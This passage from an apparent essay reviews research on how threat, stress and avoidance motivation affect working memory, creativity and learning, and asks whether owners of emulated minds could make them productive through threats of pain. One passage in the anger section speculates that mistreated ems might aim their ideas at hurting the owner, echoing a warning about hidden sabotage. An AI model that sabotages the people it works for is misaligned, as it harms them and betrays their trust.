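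*The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* (2013), from the same laboratory, used a larger set of tasks. Twenty-four adults chose a level of wrist shock that was highly uncomfortable but tolerable, and received 12 shocks in each session. They remembered letters in one session and the position of a star in the other. The strength of their blinks in response to sudden bursts of noise measured their anxiety without relying on self-report. The earlier result held for letters, and performance at 3-back was if anything slightly better under threat. For positions, threat reduced accuracy at every level of difficulty. Threat did not slow responses in either task.

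This result is hard to reconcile with the prediction that demanding tasks always suffer more. An anxious person should run out of spare effort at 3-back, yet verbal memory was unharmed at that level. The 3-back task should have been able to detect a loss, since the experimenters calculated that it was more sensitive than 1-back. Their explanation is that worry is mostly verbal and competes with the task for the same resources, so a hard task leaves less room for worry than an easy one. On this account, the body's preparations for danger continue however hard the task is, and they interfere with keeping track of positions.

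As the tasks got harder, anxiety measured by blinks fell about as much in the star task as in the letter task, but only memory for letters recovered. So a drop in anxiety is not enough to restore performance. The results conflict with the meta-analysis by Shields and colleagues, in which acute stress mainly impaired the more demanding working memory tasks. The experiments in that meta-analysis mostly tested people after a stressor, when hormones may matter more than worry.

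Other experiments have had mixed results. Shackman, Sarinopoulos and colleagues found in *Anxiety Selectively Disrupts Visuospatial Working Memory* that threat of shock impaired memory for positions but not for verbal material. In *Inhibitory attentional control in anxiety*, a heavier mental load improved people's ability to control where they looked, and did not hurt anxious people more than others. But *Affective attention under cognitive load* reports that people with an anxious temperament controlled their attention worse when the load was high. A temporary threat and a lifelong tendency to worry may affect attention in different ways.

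If worry overloads the mind, giving people something extra to remember should have the same effect as frightening them. Threat of shock reliably changes how people judge short intervals of time, but in the three studies reported in *Does Overloading Cognitive Resources Mimic the Impact of Anxiety on Temporal Cognition?* (Sarigiannidis, Kirk and colleagues, 2020), a memory load did not. At least for judging time, anxiety seems to do something other than fill up working memory.

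The threat does not impair everything. Robinson and colleagues concluded that it leaves planning intact, and people waiting for a shock can repeat a list of digits as well as usual. In several older experiments, people remembered lists of words better if they had learned them under threat. They remember faces learned under threat worse, as Buehler, Lowther and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *Independent replications reveal anterior and posterior cingulate cortex activation*. *The impact of threat of shock-induced anxiety on memory encoding and retrieval* describes the impairment on tasks like 3-back as well established, but expresses doubt about how far it extends to other tests of short-term memory.

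### The best have the most to lose

Hanson's challenge to Caplan was about the few hundred most productive people in the world, not the average student. Such people probably have unusually good working memories. Beilock and Carr (2005), in *When High-Powered People Fail*, found that a large working memory made people more vulnerable to pressure, although it might be expected to give them capacity to spare for worry.

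Live Science's *Smart People Choke Under Pressure* describes a study in which 93 students were given maths problems. In the relaxed version, students with large working memories did substantially better than those with small ones. Then the students learned that a better score would earn their team a cash reward and that maths professors were evaluating them. The scores of students with large working memories fell to the level of the other group, whose scores did not drop. Performance fell only on the problems that placed the greatest demands on working memory.

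Psychologists call a drop like this "choking under pressure". It probably happens because students with large working memories solve problems by methods that need a lot of working memory, and can't use those methods when worry takes it up. Students with small working memories were already using shortcuts. Supporting this explanation, Beilock and DeCaro (2007) found that under pressure, people with more working memory switched to the simpler strategies used by people with less. This helped them on a task where the simple strategy was best.

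*Choking under pressure and working memory capacity* later extended the result from maths to reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Again, only people with large working memories choked, and the experimenters traced this to their anxiety. *The Psychologist* reported a further test with maths problems that also measured how well people controlled their attention. Those with large working memories and good control did not choke. An owner who knew this could copy people with both. However, the pressure in these experiments came from a cash prize and an audience, which is much milder than torture.

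Here performance fell most on the hardest problems, as attentional control theory predicts, whereas in the shock experiments it did not fall on the hardest letter task. The source of the worry may explain the difference. A shock to the wrist has nothing to do with the letters on the screen, so concentrating on the letters takes people's minds off it. A student whose maths is being judged cannot escape worry by concentrating on the maths, because every difficult step is a reminder that the answer may be wrong. Caplan's threats are also tied to the task, since the em suffers if its work falls short.

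### A worker who expects punishment

Attentional control theory predicts that an em under such a threat would finish its usual number of easy tasks but spend more of its day rereading and rechecking. Its performance should suffer when it has to hold many things in mind, switch between parts of a problem, or meet a deadline that leaves no time for rereading. Messages about the quota would be especially disruptive, even if the owner meant them as encouragement.

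An em's owner could measure much of this hidden extra effort, because it would show up as computer time. In the programmer example, the anxious worker needs a third more effort for the same easy job, so if effort means running time, the owner pays for a third more computing. Relaxing the deadlines would give the em time to compensate, but it would also weaken the threat.

Making the punishment worse would help only while the em still had effort in reserve. After that, it would only add worry. The theory does not predict how quickly the harm grows as the threat becomes more severe, and the evidence comes from studies of exam nerves and tolerable shocks. There is also little evidence about real work, which alternates between concentration and waiting. If a hard verbal problem can crowd out worry, as the letter experiments suggest, an em might reason well while absorbed in a proof and then lose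 track of its reasoning during a ten-minute wait for a test to run.

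## Do people under stress have fewer or worse ideas?

Most laboratory tests of memory and attention have a right answer that the experimenter already knows. A programmer facing a fault nobody has seen before must think of possible causes before checking any of them. Psychologists define creativity as producing ideas that are both new and suited to the task. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson included creative work among the kinds for which employers mostly look to motives other than pain.

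### How psychologists test creativity

In the alternative uses test, people list as many uses as they can for an ordinary object, such as a brick. The test is usually scored for fluency, which is the number of answers, flexibility, which is the number of categories they fall into, and originality, which is often the number of answers that few other people give (Said-Metwaly, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2019, *Testing Conditions and Creative Performance*). Someone who answers "build a wall", "build a path" and "build an oven" scores 3 for fluency but only 1 for flexibility, because all three are kinds of building. Replacing the path and the oven with "prop open a door" and "grind it into red pigment" would raise flexibility to 3, and the pigment would probably count as original.

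But an answer can be rare because it is useless, and a longer list is more likely to contain a rare answer by chance. According to *Evaluating the predictive validity of four divergent thinking tasks*, many tests like this one predict a person's creative potential rather than directly measuring what the person creates.

In the remote associates test, people see three words and look for a fourth that goes with all of them. For "fall", "melon" and "works", the answer is "water". Insight problems, such as the candle problem, require people to drop an obvious approach that doesn't work. Both are easy to mark only because the experimenter already knows the solution, so neither shows whether someone could solve a problem that nobody has solved. A large vocabulary also helps with the word puzzles, and an insight problem can't test anyone who has seen it before.

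Other experimenters have people make something, such as a story or a collage, and get experts to judge how creative it is. This method comes closest to real work because the judges can consider quality as well as rarity. However, judges have their own tastes, and a collage made in one sitting is weak evidence about a project that takes months.

Scores also depend on the instructions. Said-Metwaly and colleagues pooled 38 studies that compared ordinary instructions with explicit instructions to be creative. The explicit instructions made answers more original but didn't clearly change their number or variety. Some people who give dull answers can evidently do better but don't realise the experimenter wants original ones. An em's owner could get the same improvement just by asking for creative answers.

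### What the pooled experiments found

Byron, Khazanchi and Nazarian (2010) combined 76 experiments in *The Relationship Between Stressors and Creativity* and found that the effect depended on the kind of stress. People who expected a little judgement of their work were more creative than people who expected none, but those who expected a lot were less creative. With lack of control, creativity simply fell as people had less control, which is a further problem for an owner whose punishments depend partly on luck.

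The current best estimate, from Huang and Yu's *The double-edged sword of stress* (2025), is a small loss overall, with large differences between stressors.

| Stressor | Effect on creativity (*d*, where available) |
|---|---|
| All stressors | −0.20 |
| Social evaluation, overall | −0.08 (could be chance) |
| – tests | lower |
| – expecting an evaluation | slightly lower (could be chance) |
| – competition | slightly higher (could be chance) |
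| – mild evaluation (one element) | slightly higher (could be chance) |
| – severe evaluation (three elements) | lower |
| Non-social stressors, including time pressure and physical stress | −0.45 |
| – challenging tasks | lower (could be chance) |

The average effect of social evaluation is close to zero partly because mild and severe evaluation have opposite effects. Huang and Yu found the same curve as Byron and colleagues, but their estimate of the benefit of mild evaluation was too small to distinguish from chance. The two analyses probably share many experiments, so their agreement that severe evaluation is harmful is weaker confirmation than two independent analyses would provide.

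An effect of −0.45 would put the average stressed person at about the 33rd percentile of the unstressed group. If the only useful ideas are those at the level reached by the top 2.3% of the unstressed group, the share of people who reach that level would fall from 2.3% to about 0.7% under stress, a loss of more than two thirds.

Huang and Yu found that physical stress notably reduced creativity in children. Time pressure reduced adults' creativity the most, and they held up fairly well under the other stressors. Competition seemed to help adults and adolescents but made children less creative. Physical stress is the closest of these stressors to Caplan's threat of pain, but the result for children may not apply to the people an owner would copy.

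Time pressure can make ideas worse without causing stress, because it leaves people less time to think. Said-Metwaly and colleagues pooled 12 studies of time limits and found that longer limits made answers more original, with no clear change in the number or variety of answers. The researchers suggest that the ideas that come most easily tend to be the least creative, so someone in a hurry may stop at those. A short deadline could therefore lead even a worker that felt no fear to produce worse ideas. An owner could run an em faster to give it more thinking time before the same calendar deadline.

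Surveys of offices give a more favourable picture of pressure. Wang, Lan and Li (2022), in *Challenge-hindrance stressors and innovation*, combined 149 studies covering 46,261 people in total. Challenge stressors, which are demands such as a complex job, were associated with more innovation, while hindrance stressors, which get in the way of work, were associated with less. They single out complex work and disagreements about the task as helpful challenge stressors, but not time pressure. However, *Turning Work Challenges into Creativity* cites research linking urgency and a heavy workload to more ideas.

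These surveys cannot show that the pressure produced the ideas, because managers may give the hardest and most urgent jobs to their most inventive people. The link between challenge stressors and innovation was also stronger when employees rated their own innovation, and when researchers measured stress and innovation at the same time.

### Seventy men and two creativity tests

In *Effects of acute stress on divergent and convergent problem-solving*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2020) put 35 men through the speech and mental arithmetic of the Trier test and gave another 35 men a comparable but less stressful task. Everyone then took the alternative uses test and the remote associates test. The researchers recorded heart rate and took saliva samples at intervals to measure cortisol.

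The stressed men had faster heartbeats, more cortisol and worse moods than the others, so the procedure had worked. On the uses test, their answers fell into fewer categories. On the word puzzles, they answered faster but got more wrong, much like Yerkes and Dodson's mice under strong shocks.

The experiment included only men because earlier research had suggested that this kind of stress affects women less, according to *How Pressure Can Shape Problem Solving in High-Stakes Roles* (Neal, 2026). One of the researchers, John Kounios, told Neal that people rely more on analytical, step-by-step thinking when they are anxious or afraid, while a good mood and little sense of threat support insight. That fits the narrower range of uses, but it fits the hasty mistakes less well, since someone working carefully through the possibilities would probably take longer. Neal also describes research in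 which stress mostly didn't impair performance on problems with one right answer.

Seventy men, 35 in each group, is a small sample. An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.7 or larger, and about a 13% chance if the true effect is Huang and Yu's overall average of −0.20. The Trier test combines several kinds of social pressure, so its true effect may well be larger than that average, but a single experiment this small cannot show how much larger.

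*The HPA and SAM axis mediate the impairment of creativity under stress* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later examined how stress might make ideas less original. It measured cortisol, blinking and pupil size, using the last two as rough indicators of dopamine and noradrenaline. People with higher levels of all three made more mistakes on the Wisconsin card sorting test, and people who made more mistakes thought of less original uses for objects. This suggests that stress hormones make ideas more ordinary by making it harder to leave an old line of thought. But the researchers did not manipulate flexibility separately, so people who think less flexibly might just do worse on both tests.

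Not everyone reacts to stress in the same way. In *Acute Stress Shapes Creative Cognition in Trait Anxiety*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave the creativity tests to 52 young people, half of them prone to anxiety, before and after the Trier test. Neal reports that the less anxious half produced more ideas after the stress, while the anxious half got worse at fluency, flexibility and originality. The study had no unstressed group for comparison, so practice could explain why the less anxious half improved, though it is less likely to explain why the anxious half got worse.

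Experience and personality also seem to matter. The psychologist Peter Suedfeld, who has studied people at Antarctic stations and in space simulations, told Neal that some people keep generating options under stress when others freeze. A military pilot who had improvised after a communication failure over enemy territory told Neal that the crew "defaulted to known techniques and just adapted". Adapting known techniques may be enough for a pilot, but not for a researcher whose problem has no known technique.

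### Fear, sadness and anger

Unpleasant moods differ in their effect on ideas. *A meta-analysis of 25 years of mood-creativity research* (Baas et al., 2008) combined 102 results and found no clear difference in creativity between negative moods as a whole and a neutral mood (*r* = −0.03). Sadness was not clearly linked to creativity, but fear and anxiety were linked to lower creativity, especially on measures of flexibility.

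People in positive moods were more creative than people in neutral moods (*r* = 0.15, or a *d* of about 0.30). The benefit came mainly from energetic moods such as happiness, and less from relaxation. So an owner who stopped frightening ems might remove a handicap, but calm alone would probably not make them unusually inventive.

Anger is linked to more creativity, whereas fear is linked to less. *The relationship between anger and creative performance* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 results from 2,413 people and found a positive correlation between the two (*r* = 0.18). The link was stronger for malevolent creativity, which means inventing ways to do harm. Punishment can provoke aggression as well as fear, so some mistreated ems might have more ideas than before, but many of those ideas could be about how to hurt the owner. Hanson's warning about hidden sabotage would then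 apply especially to inventive workers.

An owner might try isolating ems instead of hurting them. Zhang, Lin and Sun (2025), in *Meta-analysis of the relationship between social exclusion and creativity*, combined 56 papers covering 22,781 people and found that excluded people tended to be less creative (*r* = −0.19). They thought encouragement was especially important for young people and those who had been excluded for a long time. The correlation may overstate the effect of exclusion, since people struggling for other reasons may be both lonelier and less creative.

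### The Soviet prison laboratories

The strongest historical evidence against Hanson comes from the Soviet Union, where the secret police imprisoned scientists and engineers and had them design aircraft and weapons in prison laboratories called sharashki. According to Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki*, specialists awaiting sentence in Moscow's Lubyanka prison in late 1937 proposed the arrangement, offering to develop weapons if the police spared them hard labour in Siberia. But the Saint Petersburg Encyclopaedia lists a prison design bureau in Leningrad as early as 1931, where inmates helped design the secret police's headquarters. Another bureau later designed artillery inside the city's Kresty prison.

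The prisoners' work shows that people can do inventive engineering while the state has the power to kill them. The prisoners designed the Pe-2 bomber, and Soviet factories built more than 11,000 of the planes. Leon Theremin, who had invented an early electronic instrument, produced a listening device that the Soviets hid in a gift to the American ambassador. It transmitted conversations from the embassy for years.

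It is harder to tell how often they succeeded. A police report listed 20 weapons projects that the prisoners had completed, 12 of which went into mass production. Lateral calls this an extraordinarily high percentage. But the police had reason to make their prisons look productive, and a list of completed projects leaves out the failures. If the prisoners had also started 80 projects that failed, the share that reached mass production would fall from 60% to 12%.

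Caplan relied on the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists and did not mention the sharashki by name. Hanson objected on Overcoming Bias that Stalin's slaves were not known for high productivity. Caplan agreed on Econlib that Soviet slave labour was usually unproductive, but said this was because the camps existed mainly to crush enemies, not to maximise output. He maintained that terror motivates workers who cannot quit, "even for complex tasks". The sharashki suit his argument better than ordinary camps do, because the police ran them to get results.

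Hanson's view that threats of pain help only with routine, physical work does not explain the Pe-2. His later review of slavery on Overcoming Bias suggests a better explanation, although he did not apply it to the Soviet engineers. He described "mixed control", in which slaves in complex jobs decided many details of their work, rarely suffered pain, and could earn income or status. Some eventually bought their freedom.

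The sharashki resembled this arrangement. Lateral quotes the former inmate Lev Kopelev, who said guards first beat a prisoner until he felt he was nothing. In the sharashka, staff addressed him politely by name and patronymic and fed him better than many people ate outside. He worked in the warmth and slept on a straw mattress with a sheet. Prisoners could also hope that a successful project would earn their release. These were substantial rewards, though the threat of something worse remained. An owner who imitated the sharashki would therefore be relying on rewards as well as pain, and we cannot tell from the history how much of the work came from fear.

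Selection also explains some of the prisoners' output. David-Fox (2016), summarising research by the historian Asif Siddiqi, reports that the police targeted specialists in useful professions. Andrei Tupolev, one of the most famous inmates, was a pioneer of aircraft design whose early work included a glider and a monoplane (Glines). Suppose Tupolev was three standard deviations above average at designing aircraft, and fear reduced his ability by 0.45 of a standard deviation. He would still have been better than 99% of people. So even a substantial loss of ability might not show in what such prisoners built.

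Measuring that loss would require comparing the prisoners with equally good engineers who worked on the same projects in freedom, with similar resources. The prisoners certainly designed more aircraft than they would have if they had been sent to fell trees in Siberia, but Caplan's argument requires that they did better than they would have in freedom. The arrests also interrupted designers' existing work, and the secret police shot many other specialists, so some of what the sharashki produced may only have made up for work lost because of the arrests.

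The Soviet nuclear programme can be roughly compared with the American one, because the United States built the same weapon without threatening to execute its physicists. The Americans tested their first bomb in 1945, about three years after starting their crash programme. The Soviet Union tested its first in 1949, four years after accelerating its own programme. The Soviets had information from Klaus Fuchs, a spy at the American laboratory at Los Alamos, but they also had to rebuild a country ruined by war. The difference in speed is therefore weak evidence about the effects of fear, though the American result shows that fear was not necessary.

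The Soviet physicists had motives besides fear. Lateral also mentions curiosity, duty, almost unlimited funding and the prospect of wealth and fame. Even Stalin reportedly told Lavrenti Beria, the police chief in charge of the project, to leave the physicists in peace, since they could always be shot later.

A test flight or an explosion also shows whether an aircraft or a bomb works, but medicine in the camps had no such easy check. *Medical Research in Stalin's Gulag* (2016) describes laboratories where scientists had to produce work that pleased the camp administrators. They kept silent about mass starvation and forced labour, and often repeated official myths about diseases and about patients who faked illness. Some may well have understood what was making the prisoners ill, but they could not safely write it down.

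## When does motivation by avoidance help?

Most of the evidence on thinking has so far favoured Hanson. But people who dread making a mistake sometimes make fewer, and in several experiments threats or penalties improved performance. These experiments are the best support for Caplan's view, at least for some kinds of work.

### Avoiding failure without being afraid

Avoidance motivation is motivation to prevent a bad outcome rather than reach a good one. For example, a student might revise to avoid failing, not to come top. Fear usually comes with avoidance motivation, but people also guard against things that don't frighten them, as most people do when they lock the front door at night.

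In *Beyond Pleasure and Pain*, Higgins (1997) argued that two people can want the same good result but pursue it differently. Someone in a promotion focus treats the goal as an accomplishment and looks for gains. Someone in a prevention focus treats it as a matter of safety or duty and tries to avoid mistakes. If two programmers want a program to succeed, the one in a promotion focus might add features while the one in a prevention focus looks for ways it could crash. Upbringing can make either focus habitual, but a boss's feedback or the wording of instructions can also produce either one temporarily. Higgins linked prevention focus to calm when things go well and to agitation only when they go badly, so it is not the same as fear.

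In one experiment, Crowe and Higgins told people that their score on a word memory test would decide which of two tasks they did next. Some heard they would get a task they liked if they did well. Others heard they would avoid a task they disliked as long as they didn't do badly. People in the second group were more inclined to say they had not seen a word before. It made no difference whether the instructions emphasized success or failure.

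This result shows more caution, not a better ability to detect errors. Prevention focus helps when the mistakes it prevents are the more harmful ones. For example, a reviewer might look at 100 sound changes to a program and 100 faulty ones, and accept 84 of the sound ones and 16 of the faulty ones. A more cautious reviewer who is equally good at telling them apart might accept 69 and 7 (if the reviewers' impressions of the changes follow bell curves). The cautious reviewer makes more mistakes overall, 38 instead of 32. But if accepting a faulty change does five times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, the total harm falls from 96 to 66, counting each rejected sound change as 1.

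Crowe and Higgins also found that a prevention focus had disadvantages that matter for complex work, even though the worst outcome participants faced was a dull task. When people sorted fruit and then vegetables, those in a prevention focus more often reused the same rule, such as colour, for both. They also gave up sooner on a very difficult hidden-picture puzzle and solved fewer anagrams after meeting one that had no solution.

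The right incentive may depend on the worker. Shah, Higgins and Friedman offered people $5 for finding 90% of the words in an anagram task and $4 otherwise. They described this to some people as a chance to earn an extra dollar and to others as a chance to avoid losing one. The more people focused on preventing losses, the better they did with the second description, while those more focused on pursuing gains did better with the first. An em's owner could therefore copy people who work better when trying to avoid a loss.

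Prevention-minded people may also care less about long odds. In studies by Shah and Higgins, a better chance of success mattered less to them when the goal was important. Higgins explained that an important enough goal becomes a necessity, which people pursue however unlikely success looks. This persistence could be useful in research, where most attempts fail, although it seems to conflict with the finding that people in a prevention focus gave up sooner.

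Elliot, Schüler and colleagues (2013) concluded from two decades of research that avoidance motivation helps with tasks that require low-level persistence, close attention to detail and very little mental manipulation. Much of debugging requires more mental manipulation than that.

### Fewer slips under threat of shock

The most direct evidence that fear itself can help comes from a deliberately boring task. Robinson, Krimsky and Grillon (2013), in *The impact of induced anxiety on response inhibition*, showed 22 people a symbol every two seconds and asked them to press the space bar for an equals sign and do nothing for a letter O. More than nine in ten symbols were equals signs, so pressing became a habit and people often pressed for an O by mistake. They correctly held back on 79% of Os under threat of shock and 70% when safe. With 18 Os in each condition, the threat prevented between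 one and two mistakes per person on average. It did not make people slower or more likely to miss equals signs.

The shocks did not depend on performance, so the improvement probably came from anxiety rather than an incentive to do well. Robinson and colleagues think anxiety makes it easier to stop a habitual movement, much as a frightened animal freezes. That would fit the disputed finding that stress improves stopping. They also considered whether anxiety sharpened perception, but thought it unlikely because the two symbols are easy to tell apart.

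At the end of each block, they also asked people what they had been thinking about. Under threat, people had more anxious thoughts and fewer thoughts unrelated to the task, but they thought about the task just as often. On a task this easy, worry may mostly replace daydreaming. A programmer holding six facts in mind daydreams less, so worry may replace thoughts about the task instead.

Aylward and Robinson (2017), in *Towards an emotional ‘stress test’*, repeated the experiment with 50 people, testing each person twice. The improvement was smaller, from 64.1% to 68.5%. People also responded about 10 milliseconds more slowly under threat, so some of the improvement may have come from taking more care. In a larger collection of 157 people, the average gain was 7.2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15. Many people must therefore have gained nothing or done worse, though each person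 saw so few Os that chance accounts for some of the spread.

The benefit disappeared when the task involved emotion. In *The impact of induced anxiety on affective response inhibition*, Aylward, Valton and colleagues (2017) replaced the symbols with happy and fearful faces and tested 46 people at one public event and 55 at another. Threat slowed both groups without making them more accurate. The researchers suggest that the faces made people uneasy even when they were safe, which would have reduced the difference between the threat and safe conditions. The noise and onlookers at the events may also have affected the results.

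A lifelong tendency to worry does not seem to help in the same way as a temporary threat. In *Trait Anxiety Attenuates Response Inhibition*, anxious people were slower than others on a similar task and made more mistakes when they had to hold back a response. Threat has had mixed effects when people have to ignore distracting words. In their review of threat-of-shock research, Robinson and colleagues list two studies in which threat made this harder, one in which it made it easier and one in which it had no effect.

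Robinson, Krimsky and Grillon cite an experiment in which threat of shock made people worse at searching crowded displays but did not affect how well they searched simple ones. Watching a training run may therefore be less similar to waiting for the letter O than it seems. A frightened em might respond well to a single warning light and still overlook one odd curve among forty.

### Learning a movement faster

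Penalties can also speed up learning when the learner can see exactly what went wrong. In *The dissociable effects of punishment and reward on motor learning* (Galea, Mallia and colleagues, 2015), people moved a cursor through a target while a mirror hid their hand. The computer then rotated the cursor's path by 30 degrees, so they had to learn to aim to one side.

In the main experiment, each of 42 people received one of three kinds of points. The reward group earned 4 points for a hit and fewer for a miss, depending on the size of the miss. The punishment group lost nothing for a hit and up to 4 points for a miss. Each point was worth a penny. The punishment group started with £12 and the reward group with nothing, so both ended with about £5 to £7. The third group saw random positive points that were worth nothing.

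Galea and colleagues described learning with a model that can be written as:

$$\text{next correction} = A \times \text{current correction} + B \times \text{last error}$$

*A* is the share of the correction that carries over from one attempt to the next, and *B* is how strongly the person reacts to an error. While people were learning, *A* was about 0.96 in every group, but *B* was higher in the punishment group. If *B* were 0.1 for one person and 0.2 for another, then after five attempts the first would correct for about 11 of the 30 degrees and the second for about 19.

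In a separate experiment with 12 people, the rotation changed at random. Penalties still made people correct more strongly for the error they had just seen. This suggests that punishment made them more sensitive to errors rather than making them try a wider range of movements.

The advantage reversed when the experimenters took away the points and hid the cursor. The reward group kept aiming off to the side, while the other two groups drifted back towards their old movements. In a repeat with 22 people and a single target, punishment again led to faster learning and reward to better retention.

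In three further groups of eight people each, people also learned faster when the only penalty was a single point for any miss and when negative points had no effect on their pay, but not when the negative points were random. So a score that reflects each error may be enough, and an owner who wanted faster learning would not need to inflict pain.

Later experiments agree more about the weaker memory than about the faster learning:

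| Experiment | People | Learning under punishment | Retention under punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galea and colleagues, main experiment | 42 | faster than reward or random points | worse than reward |
| Galea and colleagues, single target | 22 | faster than reward | worse than reward |
| Hill and colleagues | 42 | faster | worse than reward or neutral feedback |
| Otake and colleagues | 64 | about the same as reward | worse than reward |

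A neutral group matters because comparing punishment with reward alone can't show whether punishment weakens memory or reward strengthens it. *Punishment Feedback Impairs Memory and Changes Cortical Feedback-Related Potentials During Motor Learning* (Hill, Stringer and colleagues, 2020) found that punished people remembered the movement worse than a neutral group who saw only two meaningless lines. *Neural correlates of individual differences in motor learning under reinforcement contexts* (Otake, Senta and colleagues, 2026) had no neutral group, but it is the largest of these experiments and the only one that didn't find faster learning.

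A similar reversal can develop over several days. In *The effects of reward and punishment on the performance of ping-pong ball bouncing*, people who lost points averaged 13.9 bounces on the first day, while the reward and control groups both averaged 9.0. By the third day, the reward group averaged 32.1 bounces, the punishment group 23.0 and the control group 19.8. A one-day version of Caplan's trial of copies could therefore make punishment look better for a job in which reward would have produced more by the end of the week.

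All of these tasks are also unusually easy to learn from. The points gave no information about direction, but people could see which way the cursor had missed and by how much. A programmer whose program gives the wrong answer rarely gets such helpful feedback. Galea and colleagues noted that the benefit of punishment seems more specific to learning from this kind of error than the benefit of reward, which appeared in several types of movement learning.

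### Creative work at a higher price

*Necessity is the mother of invention* (Roskes, De Dreu and Nijstad, 2012) reports five experiments suggesting that avoidance motivation can be useful for creative work, even though fear and anxiety go with less flexible thinking. The researchers started from the premise that people can reach original ideas either by jumping between very different kinds of idea or by working through one kind until the obvious answers run out. Someone looking for uses for a brick could jump from building to painting, or could keep listing things to build, moving from obvious ones such as an oven to less obvious ones such as a maze for mice.

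The first experiment linked approach motivation, the desire to reach a good outcome, to the flexible method, and avoidance motivation, the desire to avoid a bad one, to the persistent method. Across the experiments, people motivated by avoidance were as creative as those motivated by approach only when creativity helped them reach their goal. Otherwise they did not make the extra effort. They also found creative tasks harder and felt more exhausted afterwards, and their creativity suffered more when they had to keep something else in mind at the same time.

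This supports Caplan's argument more than most research on fear and ideas does, because the owner in his scenario would tie the threat to the em's output. If only an original solution could prevent the pain, the em would have a strong reason to make the effort. But the persistent method relies on working memory, which worry about pain also takes up. The people in these experiments had much less to worry about than the em would, because they were avoiding outcomes such as losing money.

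Deadlines are a further problem. *Time Pressure Undermines Performance More Under Avoidance Than Approach Motivation*, by Roskes, Elliot and colleagues, reports four experiments in which time pressure did more harm to people trying to avoid a bad outcome than to people pursuing a good one, even on tasks that suit careful, systematic work. Caplan's scheme would give an em both a quota and a threat. The researchers found no evidence that stressful emotions caused the effect, so an em that felt no fear might have the same weakness.

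*Motivated creativity* (2013), Roskes's doctoral thesis, concluded that avoidance motivation may work in short projects but become counterproductive in long ones, as people grow mentally exhausted. It cites the Dutch footballer Johan Cruijff's remark that playing well is much easier than preventing yourself from playing badly.

### Does self-control run out?

This account of exhaustion borrows from a theory that has held up poorly. In *Ego Depletion*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (1998) proposed that acts of will draw on a limited resource, something like strength or energy, so that one act leaves less for the next. On this view, an em that spent the morning forcing itself to be careful would have less self-control in the afternoon.

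Baumeister and Vohs (2016), in *Strength Model of Self-Regulation as Limited Resource*, defended an updated version of the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource. In the same year, Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis reported that a depletion experiment run in 23 laboratories, on more than 2,000 people in total, had found an average effect close to zero. Vohs later led a test in 36 laboratories, which found only a very small effect. Long hours do make people tired, but the evidence that a few minutes of self-control drain a general reserve is now weak.

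Some of the more surprising findings also depend on the doubtful ego depletion effect. *Ego depletion improves insight* (DeCaro and Van Stockum, 2017) reported two experiments in which people solved insight problems better after using self-control, supposedly because they then relied less on deliberate thinking. If the usual procedures barely deplete anyone, that result needs a large replication before an owner deliberately tires ems to improve their insight.

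The results on creativity hold up better, because people's reports that the work was harder and left them exhausted don't depend on any explanation of the cause. But feeling exhausted does not show that they would have done the next task badly. An owner could also avoid part of the problem by saving a rested em and starting a fresh copy for each short job. That would not help with a project that takes months, where each day's work depends on what the em learned the day before.

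### Which tasks suit avoidance?

These experiments, together with the earlier ones on punishment and stress, suggest that the following features matter most:

| Feature of the task | Favours avoidance | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | clear at once, with an obvious cause | hidden for weeks, or hard to trace |
| Correct response | already known | still to be discovered |
| Most expensive mistake | a careless act or a lapse of attention | an idea that nobody thought of |
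| Duration | minutes or hours | weeks or months |
| Mental load | little to keep in mind | many facts to combine |
| Deadline | enough time to check | too tight for checking |
| Later use | none | the worker will need the skill again |

Deleting an old database from a company's servers has most of the features in the middle column. The engineer knows the correct procedure, which is to check the name and confirm that a backup exists. The job takes a few minutes, and one careless keystroke could destroy every customer's records. An engineer who dreads that outcome will probably double-check before pressing the key. Even here, the company could get much the same care by making the program refuse to delete a database until someone types its full name.

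Finding out why a program slows down after running for several days is the opposite kind of job. Each guess about the cause takes days to test, and the engineer has to combine clues from many parts of the system. Most guesses will be wrong, so an engineer who is anxious to avoid being wrong may keep testing variations of one familiar explanation, or give up before trying the unusual one that turns out to be right.

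## What does long-lasting stress do to memory, planning and the brain?

The speech and arithmetic tasks in a Trier test take a few minutes, and a session under threat of shock rarely lasts more than a few hours. An em with a daily quota would be under threat for months. Researchers cannot ethically keep people frightened for that long, so the evidence on chronic stress comes from rats and mice, from students before exams, and from people already under strain from work, war or childhood abuse.

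### How a useful response becomes harmful

In response to a threat, the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, releases corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF). CRF makes the pituitary gland signal the adrenal glands to release cortisol, or corticosterone in rats and mice. This response is useful in a short emergency because cortisol makes energy available. The hippocampus, a region needed to form new memories of facts and events, helps to shut the response down. According to *Childhood Trauma, the HPA Axis and Psychiatric Illnesses*, stimulating the hippocampus in rodents lowers the release of these hormones, and rodents with genetic changes that weaken the hippocampus release far more.

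If the threat continues, the hippocampus is at risk. According to *Brain structure and function in adult survivors of developmental trauma with psychosis*, it is highly sensitive to excess cortisol, which impairs the growth of neurons. In 1986 Robert Sapolsky, Lewis Krey and Bruce McEwen proposed that this could become a vicious circle, in which stress hormones damage the hippocampus and it then does less to restrain them.

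Repeated stress can change the effect of CRF within days. *The Influence of Stress on Decision-Making* (Williams, Li and Phillips, 2022) describes experiments on a brain region involved in reward. In unstressed animals, CRF in this region increased dopamine and made the animals prefer the place where they had received it. After two days of repeated forced swimming, CRF had neither effect.

Acute and chronic stress also seem to affect planning differently. *Willingness to wait covaries with endogenous variation in cortisol* reports that many experiments find no effect of acute stress on people's economic choices, while a laboratory version of chronic stress made people avoid risks and prefer smaller, sooner rewards. *Strong interactions between learned helplessness and risky decision-making* reports that an hour of restraint did not make rats more impatient for food, but long exposure to corticosterone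 in adolescence did. A chronically stressed programmer might patch a fault tonight instead of spending a week on a repair that would save a month of work later.

The findings on risk are less consistent. In *Chronic Stress Alters Striosome-Circuit Dynamics, Leading to Aberrant Decision-Making*, Friedman, Homma and colleagues link chronic stress to riskier choices. They could block or imitate its effects in rodents by using light to control particular neurons, so in those animals at least, the changed circuit caused the changed choices.

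### Neurons that shrink and neurons that grow

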